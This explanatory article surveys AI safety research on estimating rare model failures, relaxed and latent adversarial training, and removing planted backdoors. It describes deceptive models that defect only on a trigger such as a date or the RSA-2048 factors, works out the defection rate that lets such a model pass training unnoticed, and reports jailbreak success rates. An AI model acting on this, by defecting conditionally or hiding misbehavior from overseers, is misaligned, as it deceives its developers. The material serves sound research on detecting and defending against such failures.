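The savings were smaller in computing time because the predictor also needs training. Including that training, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall for the median humanoid agent, but it found none for one of the five agents, which had apparently learned to handle those poses without becoming safe in general.

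### Importance sampling

Testing an agent mainly from dangerous starting conditions greatly exaggerates how often it fails in ordinary use. *Importance sampling* also samples where failures are likely, but it corrects the estimate by reweighting the results to match how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

Suppose that 1% of tracks are sharp and 99% are gentle, and that a car crashes on one in 100 sharp tracks and one in a million gentle ones. Its true crash rate is

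$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.0001.$$

In 1,000 random episodes, a tester will probably see no crashes. With importance sampling, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run 500 episodes on sharp tracks and 500 on gentle ones. The sharp tracks will produce about five crashes and the gentle tracks almost certainly none.
2. Work out how much each crash should count. Sharp tracks make up 1% of ordinary driving but 50% of the test, so a crash on one counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a crash. A crash on a gentle track would count as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.
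3. Add up the weighted crashes and divide by the number of episodes. Five crashes on sharp tracks give 5 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0001.

Random testing would need about 25 times as many episodes to be equally accurate. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

where $p$ is the ordinary probability of a starting condition, $q$ is its probability in the test, and $c_t$ is 1 if the agent failed in episode $t$ and 0 otherwise. This estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. A poor predictor makes it noisier but does not bias it.

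Uesato and colleagues proved that the most accurate choice of $q$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, which in the example means almost exactly half sharp and half gentle tracks. Sampling in proportion to $p(x)f(x)$, without the square root, would be no more accurate than random testing, because the tester would visit gentle tracks so rarely that one crash there would count as about 100 crashes.

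Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 on the driving task and 15,000 instead of 510,000 on the humanoid task. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

The method also helped choose between agents. The researchers saved 50 versions of the humanoid agent over the course of training and looked for the most reliable one. Random testing found no falls in 36 of them, even with more episodes than training had used, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Taking the last version would not have worked well, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

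### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Suppose the car in the example crashes on one gentle track in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the tester believes. The true crash rate is then about 0.0002. With 500 episodes on gentle tracks, the tester will see no crash there 95% of the time and report about 0.0001, half the true rate. Most of the remaining time, the tester will see one crash there and report about 0.002, ten times the true rate. The estimate is right on average, but a tester who runs it once will usually underestimate the crash rate.

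Uesato and colleagues acknowledged this problem and offered some protection against it. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that compares each pose with similar ones in its training data and gives a higher probability of failure when none is close. A tester can also run random testing alongside the method, which requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

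This method does not help if the final agent fails in ways that its earlier versions never did. It would therefore miss a deceptive model that waits for a sign of deployment before it misbehaves, because such a model would not fail during training.

### Rare outputs of small language models

In 2024, Wu and Hilton brought the problem to language models at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded. *Low-probability estimation*, as they define it, means estimating

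$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\big]$$

with far fewer runs than random sampling would need. Here $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $M$ is the model, and $C$ is a check that returns 1 if the output shows the behavior in question.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by modern standards. They defined failure as a harmless behavior, picking one particular *token* (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The inputs were random strings from eight recipes, such as hexadecimal characters, pieces of Spanish text or Python code ending in a colon. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per recipe. They then chose up to 256 target tokens for each, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling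 to produce most of the targets even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each input token separately:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\big(s_i(x_i)/T\big),$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ estimates how much the token $x_i$ in position $i$ raises the model's score for the target, and $T$ controls how strongly the method favors helpful tokens. It ignores combinations, so it may miss a target that appears only when the last two input tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses the model's score for the whole input instead, and explores inputs by a random walk that changes one token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

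The other two methods, called *activation extrapolation*, don't need an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on ordinary inputs and collects the internal activations from which the model computes its final scores. It splits each activation vector into $a$, the part along a direction that matters for the target, and $b$, the rest. If the parts are statistically independent, any $a$ can be combined with any $b$, so 65,000 runs give over four billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

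Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight recipes. The constant guess is the best single number for all targets. It does about as well as random sampling can on this budget.

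| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and the version that allows for combinations of tokens did better as the models grew. But none of the methods was precise. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about four times too low, or about eleven times too high.

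Even these losses make the methods look more accurate than they are. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has those probabilities in deployment. They proposed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

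They also introduced an activation-based method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. When they penalized high and low estimates about equally, this method beat the strongest alternative on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With a much heavier penalty for low estimates, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes would prefer that kind of error. But QLD overestimates because its two parts aren't really independent, and the same flaw might not raise the estimate in another model.

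ARC remained more interested in extrapolation, even though it performed worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling can succeed only if it finds inputs that cause the failure, so training a model to lower its estimate is essentially adversarial training. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

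They hoped that such estimates could also expose a deceptive model. A developer would choose an input distribution $D$ wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. A model that waits for a sign of deployment before causing a catastrophe would then have a nonzero probability of catastrophe under $D$, even if no test included that sign. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that a harmless model could not cause one by accident. Their experiments were far from this setting, since the input tokens were independent of one another and the outputs were single tokens, which a simple filter could block.

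### Forecasts from a small test to deployment

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic worked with production models and used probabilities they could measure directly. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query that a model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe after one try, but its elicitation probability is 0.001. These small probabilities are informative about risk even when a test produces no failures.

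The aim is to forecast the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, for an $n$ much larger than the test. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores eventually fall on a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b,$$

where $\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

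On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $\ln p$ by the same factor. If the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$, that factor is three quarters. The forecast is then $10^{-4.5}$ for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400, for the most dangerous in 100,000.

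The main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. The baseline for comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives errors as average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means forecasts were off by a factor of ten on average.

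| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten, which suggests that many of the others missed by several orders of magnitude. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it is less likely to give false reassurance.

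The last row of the table concerns small risks that add up over many queries. With one answer to each of $n$ queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for telltale keywords. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5. The method also worked for less hostile inputs. When the researchers varied a model's instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as power-seeking,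 the average error was 0.05. The error rose to 0.14 in the most important cases, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not.

These forecasts all covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, because checking a larger one would have required millions of queries. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same source as test queries, but real attackers adapt to the model. A line fitted to the ten highest scores also cannot predict a failure triggered by a cue that no test query contains.

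### Catastrophe as an estimation problem

ARC has since made estimation the center of its alignment plan. The starting point in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is a catastrophe detector $C$, which could be a team of language models that investigates each output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic. An adversary looks for a distribution of inputs on which catastrophes are as common as possible, while the developer trains the model to make them rare:

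$$\min_M \; \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big].$$

A model smarter than the detector might fool it. Even with a perfect detector, estimating the average by sampling would be extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. ARC's recent work addresses this second problem.

ARC hopes to calculate the average from the model's structure. Suppose the detector returns 1 exactly when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and that, judging from the structure, they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate it, while estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million runs in total. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the method's accuracy depends on how well the structure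 is understood.

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument from the structure of a network with $n$ input bits gives an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is $100/2^n$, which is practically zero for large $n$, because nothing in the known structure implies that the other inputs behave like those 100. This approach makes sense for a model that might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it looks perverse for an ordinary network. ARC believes that if the network does always return 1, a short explanation of that fact exists, and the estimator should receive the explanation as an additional input.

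The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's claim that such estimators exist. For every network architecture there should be a mechanistic estimator $G$, and for every network $M_\theta$ a short explanation $\pi$, such that $G$ takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

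The network takes two inputs, $c$ and $x$, and the goal is to estimate its average output over $x$ for a fixed $c$. The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling with the same number of runs. Because $c$ varies at random, $\pi$ cannot simply contain the answer. The summary of a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, describes the principle as a conjecture.

An estimator that only matched sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes, because sampling needs far too many runs to detect them. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure. The program's usefulness for preventing catastrophes depends on this expectation being correct.

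A 2026 account by one of ARC's researchers, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, sets out the full plan:

1. Monitor training and detect new structure as the model acquires it.
2. Convert that structure into advice for the estimator.
3. Use the estimator and a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

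The last step puts the estimator under adversarial pressure. If it misses some kind of failure, training can lower the estimate by shifting the model's failures to that kind, without making the model safer. This risk is also why ARC wants to watch training instead of analyzing the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If that could happen to a model's weights, studying them after training would not help. ARC accepts that finding the explanation might take as much computation as training itself, roughly doubling the computation needed to produce a model.

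The only part of this that exists so far is a set of estimators for fairly simple mathematical objects. The best one, according to the 2026 account, handles multilayer perceptrons, basic networks of fully connected layers, when the inputs follow a bell curve. It calculates summary statistics of the activations layer by layer and estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Its accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights, so it implies little about any particular trained network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, including counting the solutions of random logic formulas. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random perceptrons.

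The other parts of the plan are still unsolved. ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, though it now considers handling them a set of well-defined technical problems. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores how good an output is, which the researcher calls the most neglected part of the agenda. An optional addition would detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

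The biggest gap is in turning a trained model's structure into advice for the estimator. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this, and the researcher writes that continued failure to find good examples, even in simple models, would be "a huge red flag".

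## Relaxed adversarial training: describing failures without producing them

In January 2019 Christiano published an essay on worst-case guarantees that returned to the weakest point of his program, the adversary that has to find inputs on which a model fails. He argued that for some models no adversary could find such inputs, even one that understood the model perfectly. He therefore proposed *relaxed adversarial training*, in which the adversary may describe the conditions of a failure without producing an input that causes it. Hubinger, who worked on the idea at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, published a formal version that September in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making a model's own goals match the objective its developers trained it on.

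### Inputs that nobody can produce

Christiano considered it easier to recognize unacceptable behavior than to find inputs that cause it. To show how hard the search can get, he imagined a model that behaves badly only when it predicts that its input could not have appeared in training. An adversary that sees only the model's outputs has little to guide its search for such an input. Tools for inspecting the network would help because they could reveal what the model checks for.

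Knowing what the model checks for may not be enough to make it fail. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two large primes that nobody had found when Christiano wrote. Suppose that a model behaves well until its input contains those two primes, and then behaves catastrophically. Checking the primes takes a single multiplication, but finding them is enormously harder. An adversary could read the rule from the model's weights and still never produce an input that triggers it, so adversarial training would have no failures to train on. If someone published the factors years later, they would eventually appear in the model's input during deployment and trigger the failure.

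Hubinger pointed out that the same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to produce. A model trained on web text could use the date to start misbehaving in 2030, or it could wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven. In the second case, the adversary could not even show that a triggering input exists, whereas RSA-2048 is known to have factors.

### Pseudo-inputs

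Christiano's remedy was to penalize a model for what it would do on a bad input even if nobody can find that input. The adversary offers a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. He set two conditions:

- It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
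- It must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists.

These conditions are in tension, because giving the adversary more freedom makes its search easier but also makes it harder for even a good model to pass. An adversary without limits could propose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". No model can behave acceptably on those, because the description already assumes the failure, so training would penalize safe and dangerous models alike. Christiano therefore wanted to allow descriptions of what an input contains and rule out descriptions that assume the model fails.

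Hubinger uses *acceptable* in a special sense taken from Christiano. Developers can be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behavior should not make a hard task much harder. Doing nothing is always acceptable. For a self-driving car, a crash is a tragic but acceptable mistake, while deliberately concealing the crash is unacceptable. This distinction is close to Christiano's earlier one between benign and malign failures.

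### Hubinger's penalty

Write $M$ for the model, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for an amplified overseer, such as a person who can consult $M$, and $\alpha$ for a pseudo-input. In the simplest version, training asks the overseer two questions:

1. On which pseudo-input is $M$ particularly likely to act unacceptably? The answer is $\alpha$.
2. Is $M$ unacceptable on $\alpha$? The answer, $C(M, \alpha)$, is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

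The second answer is the penalty. Hubinger saw two drawbacks in this version. It relies on a rule about which pseudo-inputs to allow, and it takes an absurdly unlikely situation as seriously as a common one. He therefore treated a pseudo-input as a statement $\alpha(x)$ that is true of some inputs $x$ and false of others. With $x$ drawn from deployment, he approximated the total risk by

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\approx\; \max_{\alpha}\; P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\, P\big(\text{failure} \mid \alpha(x)\big).$$

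The new penalty is this product for the description that the adversary chooses, with the overseer estimating both probabilities.

Suppose one deployment query in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the overseer, having read the model's rule, puts the chance of failure on such a query at 99%. The penalty is then about one in a billion, which would mean about ten failures over ten billion queries. The overseer can calculate this without factoring RSA-2048. The formula also reduces the effect of unfair descriptions, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". The probability of failure on such an input is close to one for any model, but for a safe model the probability that one occurs is practically zero.

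The first probability in this penalty refers to real deployment, whereas ARC planned to estimate catastrophe probabilities over a distribution that developers construct. A critic of that plan returned to the RSA-2048 example. A constructed distribution would almost never produce the correct factors (less than once in $10^{300}$ tries if it filled in random digits), so even a perfect estimate would show almost no risk. Hubinger's formula would instead weight the factors by how often they will actually appear in deployment, if the overseer can predict this.

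The formula gives only a lower bound on the total probability of failure, because the product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate triggers, each of which always causes a failure and appears in one query in a million, and no two appear together. The largest single product is 0.0001%, but the total risk is 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Training on this penalty might reward a model for spreading the same risk over more triggers.

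A broader description, "an input that contains any of the 1,000 triggers", would recover the full 0.1%. The approximation is exact when the best description covers every failure. A commenter noted that a description true of every input does this trivially. The product is then the overall probability of failure, so the adversary has contributed nothing.

Hubinger considered dropping the adversary and asking the overseer for the overall probability of failure. He gave reasons for keeping the adversary: developers can restrict it to descriptions that are easy to check, and they can train it directly by rewarding it for finding conditions under which failure is likely. A separately trained adversary would need its own safety guarantee, which he thought might be easier to get for a narrow system such as a theorem prover.

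### Failures at random

The simplest hard case on Hubinger's list is a model that misbehaves at random. Assume that at every step, in training and deployment alike, the model behaves acceptably with the same independent probability $p$. Assume also that developers begin by treating all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ acceptable training steps, the probability density of $p$ is $(n+1)p^n$. The chance that the next $m$ steps are all acceptable is

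$$\int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^n\, p^m\, dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

so the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million acceptable training steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over a deployment of 10,000 steps and 99% over one of 100 million. Hubinger noted that the uniform starting assumption is conservative. It gives even odds, before any training, that the model misbehaves more than half the time. A developer with good reason to expect failures to be rare would calculate a lower chance of failure. Without such a reason, a clean training record is reassuring only if deployment is much shorter than training, which it rarely is.

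The estimate improves if a single failure is survivable. Hubinger found in numerical experiments that if disaster takes $d$ failures and the chance of at least one is $\varepsilon$, the chance of disaster is roughly $\varepsilon^d$. With two failures needed, the 1% falls to about 0.01%. If the two failures must be consecutive, it falls to roughly $\varepsilon^2/m$, or one in 100 million. He called these figures highly approximate. Requiring two failures at any time helps little in the long deployment, where it only reduces the risk from 99% to 98%. Continuing to train the model during deployment does not solve the problem either, because a step counts as deployment whenever developers could not recover from a failure in it.

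Hubinger did a similar calculation for a deceptive model of the kind Ziegler described, which misbehaves at random because it cannot tell training from deployment. Suppose that any misbehavior in training gets it caught, and that it only needs to misbehave once in deployment. It then does best by choosing $p$ to maximize

$$p^n\,(1 - p^m),$$

the chance of getting through training and then misbehaving at least once. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p^m = n/(n+m)$, so the chance of misbehavior in deployment is $m/(n+m)$. This is almost the same as the earlier formula. With a million training steps and 100 million deployment steps, the best rate is about one misbehavior in 22 million steps. The model would get through training unnoticed 95% of the time and then misbehave in deployment 99% of the time.

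### Conditional defection

These calculations assume that the steps are independent and identically distributed, so nothing distinguishes a training step from a deployment step. A deceptive model that can detect a difference does better by behaving well until it detects that difference, which Hubinger called *conditional defection*. The model with the RSA-2048 rule and the one that waits for 2030 both do this, so the estimates above do not apply to them.

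Hubinger suggested trying to restore the independence assumption. If developers could read a model's own estimate of which inputs are typical of training, they could use the model only on those inputs. They could also train it to stop tracking the differences between training and deployment. Either method would still leave the risk of random failures.

In another of his hard cases, which he called *suboptimality alignment*, the model is not yet deceptive but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. An adversary that looks for a stored rule will find nothing, because the model hasn't worked one out yet. So the overseer has to predict how the model's reasoning would develop in situations it has never been in. An attacker, such as another AI system, might seek out those situations.

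### Recursion and oversight

In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer consists largely of the model it is checking. He split this difficulty into two problems. The *recursion problem* is how to keep $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ from behaving unacceptably when $M$ does. The *oversight problem* is how an acceptable $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ can train an unacceptable $M$ to become acceptable.

For the recursion problem, he proposed keeping people involved and using an older version of the model that developers already trust as the overseer. Suppose that oversight still works on a model up to 1,000 training steps newer than the overseer. Every 1,000 steps, the trusted version checks the model from halfway through that stretch, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first sign of unacceptable behavior, and so on until it finds the step where the behavior began, which takes about ten checks. Developers then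 go back to just before that step and retrain differently. Oversight only has to work on the models that training passes through, which is a much weaker requirement than working on every possible model. The search assumes that unacceptable behavior, once it begins, remains visible at later checks.

Hubinger broke the oversight problem into four requirements:

1. If the overseer puts the risk of failure below some limit, the real risk must be below it.
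2. If a model's risk is above the limit, some description must exist that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary must be able to find that description without too much difficulty.
4. A model must exist, and must not be too hard to find, that the overseer is confident is safe.

For the first requirement, the overseer has to judge what a model would do under conditions that nobody can reproduce. Hubinger was somewhat hopeful about this. A condition that the model cannot detect should not change its chance of misbehaving, so the overseer only needs to know about the conditions the model can detect. An overseer that includes the model should know about all of these. This argument is most convincing for conditions the model can report when asked, but networks may also respond to patterns that they could not report.

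The second and third requirements are easier because the overseer starts out suspicious. The adversary only has to offer a plausible way for a bad model to fail that the visible parts of the network do not rule out. The same suspicion makes the fourth requirement harder, because a safe model must also be transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it is safe. Hubinger called this the most critical condition and concluded that the scheme has little chance of working without very good transparency tools. The overseer would need more information about the model than the model itself has. The relaxation therefore removes the need to produce impossible inputs, but it requires an understanding of models that nobody had in 2019.

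He sketched one way to meet it for models that contain a recognizable planner. Developers would build the network with separate parts for knowledge, planning and goals, then check that each part holds only what it should. The overseer could then concentrate on the goals.

A commenter raised what may be the most serious objection, that including the penalty in the training loss could produce a model that merely looks acceptable to the overseer, making its bad behavior harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the penalty only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, the danger is ordinary overfitting, not a model trying to fool anyone, and he thought overfitting was solvable. His reply depends on the overseer being right from early in training, because the objection would fully apply again if a model became deceptive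 unnoticed.

### Changing a model's activations

Redwood later planned to try relaxed training on simple tasks, but the version that researchers have tested most works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In 2022 Adam Jermyn proposed *latent adversarial training* as a form of relaxed adversarial training. An adversary called the *surgeon* changes some of the activations of the model in training, called the *agent*, while the agent processes an input. Training teaches the agent to behave well despite the changes.

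Jermyn considered the model that behaves badly only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. He reasoned that such a model probably contains something like a switch between good and bad behavior. The surgeon can flip this switch directly, without solving the puzzle, and training can then remove the bad behavior that follows.

The surgeon needs limits. If the aim is a model that never writes "kill", an unrestricted surgeon could make any model fail by pushing the last layer's activations toward that word. Jermyn suggested keeping the surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. These limits have the same purpose as Christiano's first condition on pseudo-inputs. Developers could find suitable values by experiment, since an agent that never improves is a sign that the limits are too loose.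 Limits that are too tight are harder to notice, because a surgeon that finds no failures could be either too restricted or facing a safe model.

One commenter doubted that choosing the right activations would be easier than searching for inputs. Jermyn worried that a model might compute in a scrambled form with no convenient switch, though he thought this unlikely unless the model was actively deceptive. He also believed the method had to start early because it could not repair a model that was already robustly deceptive.

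### Planted triggers

Researchers can test such methods on models with a *trojan* or *backdoor*, a bad behavior that they plant and tie to a trigger. The training procedure does not use the trigger, but the researchers know it, so they can measure whether training removed the behavior.

Hubinger and colleagues built *sleeper agents* of this kind in 2024. One behaved harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024, much like the date example in Hubinger's 2019 essay. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their finding that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor. If the adversary finds bad behavior on inputs without the real trigger, training on those inputs can remove the behavior everywhere except where the trigger appears. The model then responds more precisely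 to the trigger and looks safer in tests. This result is the most direct evidence that ordinary adversarial training can fail on conditional defection, though the researchers had planted the behavior, and a model that developed it in training might respond differently.

In Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, the adversary attacks activations instead of inputs. Split a network into an early part $f$, which turns an input $x$ into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns those into an output. With $y$ as the correct answer, training solves

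$$\min_{f,\,g} \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, but with the change $\delta$ applied to a hidden layer instead of the image. $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Many of the altered activations could not come from any real input. Casper and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage, because it may expose failures whose triggers developers never thought of.

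They first tried it on an image classifier with eight trojans. A small patch added to the picture triggered four of them, and a natural feature already present in some pictures triggered the other four. They then trained the classifier on clean images with one of three methods: attacks on the pixels, attacks on a hidden layer, or random changes to the hidden layer. They used many attack strengths, plotted accuracy on ordinary images against robustness, and scored each method by the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

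| Test | Extra improvement in area from attacking a hidden layer instead of the input |
|---|---|
| Images: 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack | 68% |
| Images: patch triggers | 68% |
| Images: natural-feature triggers | 1.5% |
| Injury text: attacks written by people | 1.1% |
| Injury text: planted mislabeled examples | 1.0% |

The text results come from a classifier trained on Redwood's injury data. The ordinary method attacked the numerical representations of words, because gradient methods cannot search directly over words. Hidden-layer attacks did much better than the ordinary method in two of the five tests and only slightly better in the others. They were hardly better on the natural features, which are probably the better model of conditional defection because a deceptive model would respond to something that really occurs in deployment, such as a date.

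Casper and colleagues chose which layer to attack by trying several and keeping one with high accuracy and robustness. When choosing a layer, a developer could not measure robustness to failures they had not foreseen, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

In most runs of pixel-based training, most versions of the image classifier were less robust to the unfamiliar attacks than before. In the language-model experiments, training against either input or hidden-layer attacks could, under some settings, make a model more susceptible to its trojan. So relaxed adversarial training can also have the effect that Hubinger and colleagues found with ordinary adversarial training.

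### Aiming at a particular behavior

Casper and colleagues let the adversary push the model toward any mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues aimed it at a specific one. For each prompt they had a good answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The adversary looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely,

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big),$$

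and training then teaches the model to give $y$ despite that change. The change affects only the prompt's activations, not those of the answer, and the researchers got the best results by attacking about four layers spread through the network.

Their largest test was on jailbreaks. They started with ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, then added attacks on word representations and on four hidden layers. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open chat model. Every row but the last shows how often attacks succeeded. The last row shows the score on a general knowledge test, where higher is better.

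| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (gradient-guided text search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (gradient-guided text search) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
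| GCG with many example dialogues | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| General knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The combined method beat refusal training on every attack that still sometimes worked after refusal training, but general knowledge fell by 2.6 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of attacking the hidden layers, because the last column also includes attacks on word representations. For the older Llama-2-7B, the researchers tested the two separately, and adding the hidden layers gave the best robustness on average.

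Refusal training with internal attacks also took far less computation than R2D2, an earlier defense that searches for actual text that breaks the model and trains on it. R2D2 needed about 6,600 times as many passes through the network as refusal training alone, while the version with internal attacks needed nine times as many. On Llama-2, that version matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. This supports the practical half of Christiano's argument, that an adversary's task is much easier when it does not have to produce an input.

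An automated judge decided which attacks had succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated from manual checks that in some cases most of the answers it flagged were false alarms, so the true success rates may be lower than the table shows. They also found by hand, however, that some prompts still broke the Llama-3 model. These results are good for average robustness but far from worst-case reliability, because an attack that works 3% or 7% of the time on a public model will quickly succeed for anyone who can keep trying.

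They also used the method to remove backdoors without knowing the triggers and with only a vague idea of the planted behavior. It improved on direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model to favor one answer over another, and they suggested that it solves the sleeper-agent problem. With one of the backdoors, however, adding internal attacks led to a smaller gain in reward on ordinary prompts without the trigger. The average reward on these prompts was 2.64 before training, 3.56 after the standard method and 3.08 with internal attacks added. In a third set of experiments, models trained to forget dangerous knowledge relearned it less easily when the training included internal attacks.

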